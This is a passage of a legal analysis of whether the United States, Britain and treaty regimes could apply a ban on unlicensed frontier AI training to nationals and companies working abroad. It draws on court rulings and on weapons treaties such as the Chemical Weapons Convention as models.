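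International tribunals sometimes ask which of a person's nationalities is dominant, but mainly to decide who may bring a claim against a state. The test does not decide whose laws the person must obey. A host state might still object to the United States applying its law to a dual national whose American nationality was little more than a formality, for example someone who inherited it and never lived in the United States. In the 1955 *Nottebohm* case, the International Court of Justice held that Guatemala did not have to recognise a nationality that lacked a genuine link. The case concerned Liechtenstein's right to bring a claim for its citizen, so its relevance to criminal law is uncertain.

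Permanent residents are not nationals, so the nationality principle does not cover them. States sometimes use residence as a ground for jurisdiction, and Oxman mentions tax, private law and the treatment of immigrants. The 1926 law in Blackmer's case also applied to people "domiciled" in the United States, but Blackmer was a citizen, so the U.S. Supreme Court did not have to decide whether Congress could summon a foreign resident back from abroad.

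The United States would have a fairly strong claim to authority over a French engineer with a home and family in California who spent six months on a training run in Abu Dhabi. Its claim would be weak if she had moved to Abu Dhabi permanently and kept only an unexpired US residence card. France could claim authority over her in either case because she is a French national.

Whether a ban based on nationality reaches a former citizen depends on when she gave up her citizenship. Blackmer lost partly because he had "continued to be" a citizen. An American who gave up her citizenship before joining a foreign project would no longer be subject to the ban. If she gave it up after an unlicensed run, she could still be prosecuted for it. A draft convention that Harvard scholars published in 1935, which still influences this area of law, would let a state prosecute anyone who was its national either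 at the time of the crime or at the time of the trial.

An engineer could escape a ban based on nationality by changing her citizenship in advance. A state could try to deter this by making researchers accept lasting obligations before they receive a licence or learn sensitive information. The host state might refuse to recognise these obligations, which would be based on the researchers' earlier consent and their conduct at home.

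### The host state's objection

A host state could complain that a ban on foreign engineers' work interferes with its right to choose its own technology policy. Many governments now consider AI a matter of national independence. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) cites a count by the Center for a New American Security, which found nearly 130 national projects in more than 50 countries to build AI capabilities free of foreign control as of January 2026. Oxman observes that a new statute can provoke protests before anyone enforces it, because it implies a threat of enforcement.

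The home state can reply that both states may make law for the same person, though only the host state may enforce its law in its own territory. In its 2006 study, the United Nations Commission noted that making a law for conduct abroad interferes less with another state than trying cases or enforcing the law there.

The *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986 supports this reply. The International Court of Justice held that unlawful intervention involves coercing another state on matters that state may decide for itself. The court did not regard the American trade embargo on Nicaragua and cuts in aid as breaking this rule of customary law, although it found that the embargo broke a friendship treaty between the two countries. If a state may withhold its trade, it can probably also forbid its citizens to help with a foreign AI project, since the host state would remain free to train the model with other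 people.

The objection would be stronger if the ban also applied to the host state's own citizens. The Commission's study calls laws that do this to pursue foreign policy goals particularly controversial. It gives the example of American sanctions laws from 1996, which were aimed partly at foreign companies that did business with Cuba or Libya. Other governments protested and passed blocking statutes, and the United States eventually agreed to suspend the disputed provisions.

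### Foreigners who train dangerous models

To prosecute a French engineer for a training run in Abu Dhabi, the United States would need a ground other than nationality. It might claim that the run affects its territory. In the *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted this reasoning because a collision had killed people on a Turkish ship, which the court treated as Turkish territory. A training run usually creates only a risk, which may not cause harm in the United States for years, if ever.

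The 1987 Restatement also covered conduct *intended* to have a substantial effect in a state's territory, but most AI developers do not intend a catastrophe. If an escaped AI system caused deaths or destroyed property in the United States, an American court could probably try the people responsible. A law meant to prevent the disaster would need a ground for jurisdiction that applies before the harm occurs.

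Protective jurisdiction can apply before any harm has occurred. States have mostly used it against narrow offences, such as lying to their officials or attacking their diplomats. The Commission's study found that some states had extended it to terrorism, including through an American law on missiles that can destroy aircraft. A legislature could argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be at least as dangerous.

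The 1987 Restatement, however, refers to conduct "directed against" a state's security. A foreign military programme to build AI for attacking American networks might fit that description, but commercial development of a chatbot would not, even if the system were just as hard to control. If the United States interpreted the phrase broadly enough to prosecute foreign developers because their models might endanger Americans, China could claim the same power over engineers in San Francisco. Most governments would probably resist such claims.

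A treaty could give member states a firmer basis for prosecuting training done abroad. The UN Convention against Torture requires members to prosecute or extradite suspects found on their territory. Members of a training agreement could adopt the same rule for unlicensed frontier training and then arrest a foreign engineer who landed in London or New York. Her own country could still object if it had not joined, because it had never agreed that her work was a crime.

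### Computing on ships and in orbit

According to Oxman, a ship on the high seas and everyone on board generally fall under the law of the country that registers the ship. If a developer put a data centre on a ship with a Liberian flag, Liberia's law would apply there. An American engineer on board would remain subject to American law as a citizen. Once the ship entered another country's territorial waters, that country could claim authority over it too.

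Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives a similar power to the state that registers a satellite. An orbiting data centre registered in the United States would stay under American jurisdiction wherever it flew. The treaty also goes further than the law of the sea on private companies, because Article VI makes states responsible for their national activities in space and requires them to authorise and supervise private operators. A member state would therefore already have a duty to supervise its companies' computing in orbit, though not a duty to refuse a licence for frontier training.

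## When would a court read a training ban as applying abroad?

Suppose Congress passed a law that read only "no person may train a covered model without a licence". American courts would probably not apply it to a run that took place entirely abroad, even if every engineer was a US citizen. They might well apply it to a run that a team in California directed on foreign servers, though the precedents are not clear. Congress could remove that doubt with clearer wording. It can almost certainly bind citizens abroad when it carries out a treaty, and probably can without one, but judges disagree about where that power comes from. British courts start from a similar presumption that laws do not apply abroad, but the constitution does not limit Parliament's power to bind people abroad.

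### The presumption against extraterritoriality

In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 did not protect Americans working abroad for American employers. Boureslan, a US citizen born in Lebanon, worked in Saudi Arabia for the Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco), a Delaware corporation. After Aramco dismissed him in 1984, he sued under Title VII, alleging discrimination over his race, religion and national origin. Both sides accepted that Congress could have written a law that covered Americans in his position, but the majority found no clear sign that it had.

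Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, identifies three gaps in Title VII that weighed against applying it abroad. The agency that enforced the law could demand documents and witnesses only from within the United States and its territories. The rules on where to sue were written for cases in which the employer's conduct or records were in an American state. Congress had not addressed conflicts with foreign law, although it had done so when it extended its age discrimination law to workplaces abroad. Eight months after the ruling, Congress amended Title VII to protect U.S. citizens working overseas.

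A court would probably look for similar provisions in a training ban. A power to demand records from foreign data centres, or an exemption for engineers whose host state compels them to work, would suggest that Congress had foreign training in mind. If the ban provided only for inspections of American sites, the court would more likely treat it as domestic.

This rule is called the presumption against extraterritoriality. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as a rule for interpreting statutes, not a limit on Congress's power, and cited Harry Blackmer's case for the distinction. Justice Scalia's opinion said that a statute applies abroad only if it clearly indicates that it does. He rejected the approach lower courts had used for decades, which was to guess whether Congress would have wanted its securities law to cover a foreign fraud if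 it had thought about the matter.

In *Morrison*, Australian investors who had bought National Australia Bank shares outside the United States alleged that executives at the bank's Florida subsidiary had manipulated financial models. They lost even though much of the alleged deception took place in Florida, because the law focused on purchases and sales of securities in the United States. Within a month, Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which restored the law's wider reach in cases that the government brings.

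Six years later, in *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016), the court turned this reasoning into a two-step test. A judge first asks whether the provision clearly applies to conduct abroad. If it does not, the judge identifies the provision's "focus" (the conduct it regulates, or the people and interests it protects) and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

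### Does "no person" cover people abroad?

The imagined ban would almost certainly fail the first step because "no person" is general wording. In *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that words such as "any" and "every" do not overcome the presumption. The trademark law in that case defined commerce as all commerce that Congress may lawfully regulate, which includes trade with foreign countries, and the Court found that even this was not enough.

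Reading "no person" literally would also cover too much. In Boureslan's case, the majority noted that Title VII gave judges no basis for separating American employers abroad from foreign ones, so if the law applied abroad, it would also have covered a French employer of an American in France. Similarly, a judge who wanted "no person" to bind only Americans abroad would have to add a limit that Congress had not written.

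A statute can apply abroad without using the word "extraterritorial". The European Community sued the cigarette company RJR Nabisco under RICO, a racketeering statute, accusing it of laundering drug money through cigarette sales. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) explains how the company's argument against applying RICO abroad failed at the first step. RICO does not mention foreign conduct, but it builds on a list of other crimes, some of which expressly apply abroad. The money laundering offense, for example, covers conduct outside the United States when the defendant is a US national. The court therefore held that RICO's criminal provisions apply abroad to the extent that those listed crimes do.

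The RICO reasoning might help prosecutors if Congress added unlicensed training to a statute that already covers citizens abroad. It would help little if the foreign wording appeared elsewhere in the same act, because judges apply the test to each provision separately. In *Morrison*, one section of the securities law expressly covered certain foreign transactions, and the U.S. Supreme Court took this as evidence that the other sections did not. A court could likewise decline to apply a training offence abroad if the offence was written in general terms and another part of the statute forbade Americans to send model weights to foreign laboratories.

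A court would also consider separately whether a ban's remedies apply abroad. In *RJR Nabisco*, four of the seven justices taking part held that private plaintiffs could recover only for injuries to business or property in the United States, although the criminal provisions applied more widely. A training ban could therefore let the government prosecute an American for a training run in Abu Dhabi but give victims abroad no claim for damages.

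A treaty could give a judge some reason to read "no person" more broadly if it committed the United States to restrain its nationals wherever they were, and Congress stated that it was carrying out that commitment. The argument would be much weaker if the treaty used an ambiguous phrase such as "within its jurisdiction". Even with a clear treaty, "no person" would still not distinguish Americans from foreigners.

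### A run directed from California on servers abroad

Suppose engineers in San Francisco write the training code, start the run on rented chips in Abu Dhabi, monitor it and restart it when it fails. The plain ban does not clearly cover foreign conduct, so the court would move to the second step and ask where the relevant conduct occurred.

The focus of this ban seems to be the act of training. Prosecutors would argue that training is something people do, and that these people did it in San Francisco, using the foreign chips as tools. *RJR Nabisco* supports this argument, since a case remains domestic if the relevant conduct took place in the United States "even if other conduct occurred abroad". The defence would answer that training is a computation, that the law counts arithmetic operations to decide whether training needs a licence, and that all of those operations happened in Abu Dhabi.

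A similar difficulty arose when federal agents had a warrant for a customer's emails, which Microsoft stored in Dublin but could retrieve from the United States. In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York refused to enforce the warrant, holding that the statute governing it focused on the privacy of stored messages and that any invasion of privacy would happen where Microsoft kept them. Several magistrate judges elsewhere disagreed in cases about Google, because the company would disclose the data in the United States. Congress settled the question in 2018, before the U.S. Supreme Court could decide the Microsoft case, by requiring providers to hand over data wherever they store it.

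Prosecutors probably have the better argument about training, because the ban would punish the person who trains the model and have little to do with where anyone stores information. Their argument would be weaker if Congress defined training as "performing" more than a set number of operations, since that would tie the offence to the chips that perform them.

*Abitron* removes another argument prosecutors might use, that a law covers foreign conduct because of its likely effects in the United States. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, sued European companies that had sold copies under its name, mostly in Europe. A jury awarded it about $96 million for sales around the world. All nine justices set aside the appeals court's judgment but split five to four on the reasoning. Justice Sotomayor and three colleagues would have applied trademark law to foreign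 conduct that was likely to confuse American consumers. Justice Alito's majority held that the infringing use itself had to happen in the United States. He wrote that a test based on likely effects would leave the presumption against applying American law abroad with little force.

Under Sotomayor's test, prosecutors could argue that a training ban focuses on protecting Americans from a dangerous system, so a run anywhere in the world that endangered Americans would count as domestic. The majority's test rules this out by requiring domestic conduct. The Transnational Litigation Blog post criticises this requirement because it can exclude the cases Congress cared about when its aim was to prevent harm. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon* reports a more general objection to the second step from legal scholar Lea Brilmayer. In her view, judges require emphatic wording from Congress at the first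 step but decide for themselves at the second which domestic contacts matter.

A parent company that leaves the engineering to its Emirati subsidiary would have a stronger defence than the team in San Francisco. In *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021), people who said farms in Ivory Coast had enslaved them as children sued American companies that bought cocoa from those farms. They argued that the companies had made their main business decisions in the United States. The U.S. Supreme Court held that such general corporate activity was not enough. A board vote in San Francisco to fund a foreign run looks much like those decisions, so the plain ban probably would not cover it.

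Congress could instead forbid a specific act at home. ION Geophysical made parts in the United States for a system that surveys the ocean floor, then shipped them abroad for assembly. Its competitor WesternGeco won damages for lost profits under a patent provision on exporting components. According to SCOTUSblog's *WesternGeco LLC v. ION Geophysical Corp*, the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 in 2018 that this was a domestic use of the provision, because the provision's focus was the act of exporting the parts. An offence of sending training code, model weights or chips abroad for an unlicensed run would work the same way, and the defendant would have committed it before the foreign run began.

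### A run directed and carried out abroad

If the engineers also work in Abu Dhabi, all of the relevant conduct is foreign, so a court has little to decide and need not identify the statute's focus. The engineers' American citizenship does not change this, just as Boureslan's did not help him, and neither would proof that the model might eventually harm Americans.

Prosecutors could try charging someone in the United States with conspiring to carry out the foreign training run. American courts generally give conspiracy the same geographic reach as the planned crime. So if the ban does not cover training in Abu Dhabi, an agreement in California to train there is not a conspiracy to violate it.

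### The exception in *United States v. Bowman*

Prosecutors' best hope would be an older ruling about a fuel-oil fraud. A US government corporation owned the steamship *Dio*. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Bowman*, the ship's master and its engineer, Bowman, planned to order 1,000 tons of oil in Rio de Janeiro, accept only 600 and arrange payment for all 1,000. The statute against defrauding government corporations did not mention crimes abroad.

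In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal fraud law applied to three U.S. citizens' conduct abroad, although the law did not say so. The Court reasoned that Congress need not expressly extend a law to citizens overseas when the crime directly injures the government and does not depend on where it is committed. It said that courts should presume laws on ordinary crimes against private people, such as murder or burglary, apply only domestically unless Congress provides otherwise. The Court left open whether the law bound a fourth suspect, who was British.

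A prosecutor could argue that unlicensed frontier training belongs in the first group, because a developer can train anywhere with enough chips and could easily avoid a ban confined to American soil. If the ban implemented a treaty, Americans who trained abroad could also damage the government's standing with its partners. But the licensing rule would mainly protect the public, and breaking it would not take the government's money or obstruct its officials. In 2013 the federal appeals court in New York limited *Bowman* to laws that protect the government's right to defend itself, and applied the ordinary presumption to criminal securities fraud. A training ban would probably fall outside the exception in that court, unless Congress described unlicensed training as a threat to the armed forces or the state itself.

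### Decisions of 2025 and 2026

The Transnational Litigation Blog post, from June 2026, still describes *RJR Nabisco* as the leading decision on the presumption. The best-known later ruling on claims about conduct abroad, *Cisco Systems v. Doe I*, came on 23 June 2026. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, the justices held that federal courts may not create new private claims under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that foreigners had used to bring human rights suits. The ruling limits who may sue but does not change the test for where a statute applies.

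*David Bowker and Alyson Zureick Examine How Three Supreme Court Rulings Are Reshaping Transnational Litigation* (WilmerHale, 2026) groups *Cisco* with two decisions from the same term about property that Cuba confiscated. The two Cuba rulings may help plaintiffs who sue under the Helms-Burton Act, in which Congress deliberately targeted business abroad. They would offer little help with a statute that doesn't say whether it applies abroad.

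### Can Congress bind citizens abroad by carrying out a treaty?

Even if a ban clearly states that it applies abroad, Congress needs a constitutional power to enact it. The treaty power would be the safest basis. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld federal hunting limits that implemented a treaty with Britain on birds migrating between the United States and Canada. Two lower federal courts had struck down a similar law that had no treaty behind it. Justice Holmes wrote that if the treaty was valid, so was a statute necessary and proper for carrying it out.

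*Bond v. United States* (2014) showed that some justices dislike this rule. Carol Anne Bond had put irritant chemicals on things her husband's lover would touch, giving the woman a minor burn. Prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices sided with her. Six read the statute as not covering such a local crime, which let them avoid reconsidering *Holland*. The other three thought the Constitution barred the prosecution, and Justice Scalia argued that Holmes had been wrong.

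A ban on frontier training would be much easier to defend, because it concerns a few very expensive projects that several governments have agreed to control. Even justices who want to limit treaties to international matters could accept it. A low threshold might cause more trouble, because if the ban covered a university laboratory with a modest cluster, a defendant could cite *Bond* and ask the court to read the statute narrowly.

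The treaty would have to be formal, which requires the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can make many international agreements without such a vote, but it is less clear that *Holland* would allow Congress to use them to go beyond its other powers. The statute must also help to carry out what the treaty requires. If members had promised only to stop training on their own territory, a defendant could argue that punishing Americans in Abu Dhabi did nothing to fulfil that promise. The government could reply that Congress may stop Americans from evading the agreement. Judges usually require only a rational connection between the statute and the treaty, so the government would have a good chance of winning.

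### What if there is no treaty?

Without a treaty, Congress could still ban unlicensed training at home under its power over interstate commerce, since frontier training is a large commercial activity. To ban training abroad, Congress would rely first on its power to regulate "Commerce with foreign Nations". Appeals courts have disagreed about how much this power covers, mostly in cases about Americans who sexually abused children overseas.

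In *United States v. Clark* (2006), the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the conviction of an American who lived in Cambodia and had paid children for sex. The majority reasoned that his travel from the United States and the commercial transaction abroad were enough of a link to foreign commerce. In *United States v. Park* (2019), the appeals court in Washington, D.C. allowed the prosecution of an American living in Vietnam under the same law, although he was not accused of paying. It reasoned that the law helped to carry out a United Nations protocol against the sexual exploitation of children.

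*United States v. Rife* (2022) most clearly rejected the broad view of foreign commerce. Micky Rife, an American teacher, had abused pupils in Cambodia, with no payment involved. The appeals court for Kentucky and three other states held that, to the Constitution's framers, foreign commerce meant trade between the United States and other countries, not whatever an American did inside a foreign country after travelling there. The court still upheld his conviction, but apparently only because of the same United Nations protocol.

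Frontier training would fit the commerce power better than Rife's crime did. A company that sends money and chips from the United States, or sells the resulting model to Americans, is trading with a foreign country even on the narrow view. The hard case is an American employee of an Emirati company that uses local money, buys its chips elsewhere and sells nothing to the United States. *Clark* would probably support a ban on her work, since it is paid and commercial, but *Rife* probably would not, because her salary and the training run are both part of commerce within the UAE.

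Her place of arrest could therefore matter. Under federal law, a crime committed wholly abroad is generally tried in the district where the authorities arrest the defendant or first bring her. The same engineer would have a better constitutional argument if agents arrested her at Detroit airport, where *Rife* is binding, than if they arrested her in Los Angeles, where *Clark* is. Disagreements like this often reach the U.S. Supreme Court. Justice Thomas warned in a 2017 dissent against a reading that would give Congress power over economic activity throughout the world.

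The government could also cite Blackmer's case, in which the justices treated the power to call a citizen home as inherent in sovereignty. But they did not explain how far that power extends, and a duty to testify in a criminal trial is much narrower than a ban on a whole line of work. Congress could perhaps also tax unlicensed training by citizens anywhere, since in *Cook v. Tait* (1924) the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the United States to tax a citizen living in Mexico on income from Mexican property. A court might treat a ruinous tax as a penalty, though, and require a different constitutional basis.

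### Due process and fair notice

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to punish anyone without due process. Under this rule, some appeals courts require a sufficient link between a defendant and the United States, so that a prosecution for foreign conduct is not arbitrary or unfair. In *Clark*, the court held that citizenship alone was a sufficient link. A due process defense would therefore give an American engineer little help, but a French colleague with no ties to the United States could use it.

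Fair notice may cause more difficulty. In 2011 the appeals court in New York rejected a complaint from foreign arms dealers who had not expected to face trial in the United States, because they understood that their conduct was criminal and that they could be prosecuted somewhere. An engineer on a training run in Abu Dhabi might reasonably believe the work was not a crime anywhere, since the host government may have approved and paid for it. Ignorance of the law is generally no excuse for Americans, but a junior engineer might not know how much compute the whole run would use. Congress could deal with this by punishing only people who knew, or recklessly ignored, that the run was above the threshold and had no licence.

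In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court gave Congress more room to bring foreign organisations before American courts. It upheld a law that allowed suits against two Palestinian bodies over attacks that had injured Americans abroad, holding that the Fifth Amendment does not restrict federal courts in the same way as the Constitution restricts state courts. The decision might help the government sue a foreign developer, but it concerned where a civil case may proceed and did not settle whose conduct abroad Congress may make a crime.

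### The British presumption

British judges also presume that Parliament intends its laws to cover only conduct at home. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, applied this rule in 1980 to an airline that had carried live birds to London in conditions that killed most of them. It held that the airline had committed no offence over birds that died before the aircraft entered British airspace. Lord Diplock said that Parliament would need clear and specific words to make conduct abroad a crime, and that the presumption was even stronger for foreigners.

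British judges are sometimes more flexible outside criminal law. The law against unfair dismissal did not state where it applied, but in *Lawson v Serco* (2006) the House of Lords allowed claims in three cases about staff who worked wholly or partly overseas, including a security supervisor at a British air base on Ascension Island. The judges found that the jobs had strong enough links to Britain. Boureslan might have done better under that approach, since his employer had hired him in Houston. Courts would more likely read a criminal training ban in the strict way Lord Diplock described.

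Prosecutors would have a helpful precedent if a training run were directed from London on foreign servers. In 2010 the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men for posting racially inflammatory writing from England to a website on a server in California. The test was whether a substantial measure of the criminal activity had taken place in England, and the judges found that it had. Engineers who designed and launched a run from London would probably meet the same test. ControlAI's draft bill uses very similar wording, referring to "a substantial part" of the steps.

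A British training ban would need an express clause to reach a British engineer who did all the work in Abu Dhabi. A common form of clause applies an offence to acts outside the United Kingdom if a British national or a company formed under British law commits them. Section 72 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 does this for British nationals who abuse children abroad. The Bribery Act 2010 also covers people who ordinarily live in Britain. A similar clause in a training ban would cover a French researcher based in London who spent six months on a training run overseas. Section 17 of the Terrorism Act 2006 applies certain offences to acts abroad by people of any nationality. Parliament would probably find it hard to justify so wide a clause for commercial AI work that is legal where it takes place.

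A regulator's powers would need similar wording. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its general power to demand documents against an American company that had no business premises in Britain and kept the documents abroad. A British AI regulator with an equally general power could not count on obtaining training logs from an Emirati developer.

Parliament does not need a treaty or a commerce clause to pass a training ban that applies abroad. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings observed that Parliament could make it an offence to smoke in the streets of Paris. British courts would have to apply such a law, even though French police would ignore it.

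The territory whose law an act changes is called its extent, and it can be narrower than the territory where the act binds people. An act that extends only to the United Kingdom can still bind a British citizen in Bermuda, but it does not become part of Bermuda's law. Parliament can include a power in the act for the government to extend it to Bermuda by Order in Council, which is legislation that ministers draft and the monarch approves. Bermuda's police and courts could then enforce the ban against anyone who broke it on the island.

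## How do weapons treaties bind nationals outside their country?

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to punish their own citizens for chemical weapons work anywhere in the world, including in countries that have not joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty contains a similar duty but has never entered into force. Neither treaty requires members to punish their companies for acts abroad, though Britain does. A training ban could copy these clauses almost word for word, but it would be harder to enforce because nearly every government has outlawed chemical weapons, while few restrict AI training.

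### The clauses in three treaties

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires members to prohibit chemical weapons work by natural persons (human beings) and legal persons (companies and similar bodies) on their territory and anywhere else under their jurisdiction. Members must also not permit it in places they merely control, such as land their army occupies. Paragraph 1(c) requires them to extend their criminal law to acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". A Dutch chemist who made nerve gas in Egypt, which has not joined the convention, would therefore break Dutch law.

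The Chemical Weapons Convention uses "jurisdiction" for places and adds a separate clause for citizens abroad. Negotiators would hardly have needed that clause if "jurisdiction" already covered citizens everywhere. This supports a territorial reading of the word in MIRI's draft AI treaty, which doesn't explain it.

Article III of the test-ban treaty follows the same pattern. According to *Article III*, an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, negotiators agreed that penalties at home could be criminal, civil or administrative. If citizens break the ban abroad, a state is expected to act when they are in its territory, according to the analysis.

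The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, are still holding it up. The *Guide to CTBT National Implementation Measures* (2026), from the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty, describes the treaty as pending. Canada passed an implementing law early, but the schedule containing the treaty was still not in force in June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998). An AI treaty that required ratification by every state with large computing clusters could stall in the same way. Members could avoid this delay by setting their own dates for their national bans to take effect.

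The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is older and vaguer. Article IV, in the National Academies Press reprint, requires members to prohibit and prevent biological weapons work "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". The final document of the 2011 review conference, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is more specific. It calls on members to cover acts anywhere by "natural or legal persons possessing their nationality", but only "if constitutionally possible", so it is closer to a request than a duty. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) reports that members dropped the article-by-article review in 2022 because they could not agree on it.

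British practice suggests that governments did not always think Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention covered citizens abroad. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 applied only to conduct at home until Parliament extended it in 2001.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses a third kind of wording, which requires members to suppress prohibited acts by persons, or on territory, under their jurisdiction or control. This covers people as well as places, so it is closer to MIRI's draft than the chemical weapons clause is. Like MIRI's draft, it leaves unclear whether a citizen who has emigrated is covered.

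| Treaty | Status | Citizens abroad | Companies abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | In force since 1997 | Members must cover them | Not mentioned |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Not in force | Members must cover them | Not mentioned |
| Biological Weapons Convention | In force since 1975 | Depends on the meaning of "jurisdiction"; a review conference asked members to cover them | Same as for citizens |
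| Mine Ban Treaty | In force since 1999 | Depends on the meaning of "jurisdiction" | Same as for citizens |
| MIRI's draft AI treaty | Proposal | Depends on the meanings of "jurisdiction" and "entity" | Depends on the meaning of "jurisdiction" |

### Why the clauses leave out companies

FAS notes that the test-ban clause on conduct abroad does not cover corporations, but gives no reason. One likely reason is that when diplomats negotiated these treaties in the 1990s, many countries did not hold companies criminally responsible for anything. Germany still punishes them only with administrative fines. Another likely reason is that states disagree about what makes a company theirs. Some go by the law under which it was formed, others by where its managers work.

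A state can go further than the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires, because international law already lets it regulate its own companies abroad. The CTBTO guide advises governments to make companies liable too and, as a last resort, their directors.

The treaties also ban helping others with prohibited activities, which narrows the gap in their coverage of companies acting abroad. If a California company ordered nerve gas from a plant in Egypt, it would be assisting a prohibited activity from American territory, where the treaty covers companies. A company that acted entirely through an overseas branch might still not be liable, though its employees who are citizens of its home country would be.

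A gap in liability for companies would matter more for AI training than for chemical weapons. A single skilled chemist can make a dangerous quantity of poison, but a frontier training run needs an organisation that can pay for thousands of chips. If only individuals were liable, a company could staff its foreign branch with engineers of other nationalities and keep the model they trained.

### The American and British statutes

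The United States implemented the chemical weapons treaty through section 229 of its federal criminal code, the statute at issue in *Bond*. Subsection (c) extends the offence to conduct abroad by a "national of the United States". It also covers attacks on American nationals abroad and on US government property anywhere, though the treaty requires neither. Section 175, the main biological weapons offence, likewise applies abroad when an American national commits the crime or is its victim. Both offences can carry a life sentence.

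Both sections use immigration law's definition of a national, which covers citizens and a small group of people, mostly from American Samoa, who owe the United States permanent allegiance. They would therefore not cover most work abroad by a French chemist with a US residence card. The definition is also hard to apply to a company. A training ban that used it would bind the American engineers in Abu Dhabi but probably not their employer, even if the employer was a Delaware corporation.

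Two British weapons statutes cover companies as well as individuals. Under section 3 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, the ban on making, possessing or using chemical weapons applies abroad to UK nationals, Scottish partnerships and bodies incorporated under the law of any part of the United Kingdom. Part 6 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 calls the same group "United Kingdom persons". It extended the 1974 biological weapons offence to them wherever they act and created a similar offence for nuclear weapons.

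Section 50 of the 2001 Act makes it a crime for a UK person, at home or abroad, to aid or incite a non-UK person to do something overseas that would break the weapons laws if a UK person did it. An Emirati subsidiary is not a UK person, but its British parent would still be liable if it helped the subsidiary to make a chemical weapon. A British training ban with equivalent wording could punish the parent for sending money, code or engineers to the subsidiary's unlicensed run, without claiming authority over the subsidiary.

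Like the American sections, and unlike the Bribery Act 2010, the British definition does not depend on residence. Hong Kong's chemical weapons bill was narrower and applied abroad only to Chinese nationals who were permanent residents of Hong Kong, according to a briefing from the territory's Legislative Council. The briefing cites the treaty's clause on nationals as the reason.

Germany does not normally punish its nationals for acts abroad that are legal where they happen, but it made an exception for chemical and biological weapons. In the 1980s the German company Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. A German court sentenced the company's head to five years in prison in 1990, but for export and tax offences. Parliament then extended the weapons law to Germans who help develop such weapons abroad, even where local law allows it.

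### Licences within weapons bans

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows some use of the chemicals it covers, because laboratories need small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and antidotes. In a checklist for legislators, the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, says national laws should provide for licensing of facilities that produce Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that includes sarin and mustard gas. Each country may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total and, with some exceptions for small quantities, must make them at a single government-approved facility. This resembles the proposals for one licensed AI developer, except that every member country may have its own facility.

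The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex forbids members to produce or use Schedule 1 chemicals outside the territory of member states. The treaty's clause on nationals covers any activity forbidden to a member, so it arguably extends this rule to individuals. On that reading, a Dutch scientist could not move her sarin research to Egypt, which is not a member, even to develop an antidote. A treaty on AI training could similarly bar members from licensing frontier runs in non-member states.

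National laws may not extend the rule that far. Section 19 of Britain's 1996 Act requires a licence to make or keep Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes, but the clause on UK nationals and companies abroad covers only the weapons offence in section 2. British statutes are presumed not to apply to conduct overseas, so the licensing requirement probably applies only at home. A training ban that copied the Act's structure could have the same problem. Its main rule would be the licence requirement, so its clause on nationals would have to refer to that requirement directly.

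The nuclear offence in the 2001 Act is a better model. It forbids anyone to develop or produce a nuclear weapon without the Secretary of State's authorisation, and it applies to UK persons abroad. The same structure would work for a ban on unlicensed training runs above the compute threshold. The US Atomic Energy Act also uses authorisations for civilian nuclear work.

### The prosecution of Frans van Anraat

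Frans van Anraat, a Dutch citizen, is the best-known businessman convicted of supplying a foreign chemical weapons programme. The European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) describes how he bought more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, in the United States and Japan between 1984 and 1988 and sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians and against its own Kurdish population, including in the March 1988 attack on Halabja, which killed thousands.

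Italian police arrested him in 1989 at the request of the United States, but he was soon free and went to live in Iraq. Dutch law had little effect on him for about fourteen years because Iraq, his customer, protected him. He returned to the Netherlands in 2003, after the American invasion, and Dutch police arrested him the following year.

Dutch prosecutors charged Frans van Anraat with complicity in genocide and in war crimes. The trial court acquitted him of the genocide charge because prosecutors could not prove that he had meant to help destroy the Kurds, but sentenced him to 15 years for complicity in war crimes. In 2007 the appeal court raised this to 17 years. It found that he had supplied thiodiglycol purely for profit, knowing what it was for, and that from 1985 Iraq depended entirely on him for the chemical because other suppliers had stopped. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the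 conviction in 2009 but took six months off the sentence because the case had lasted so long, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*.

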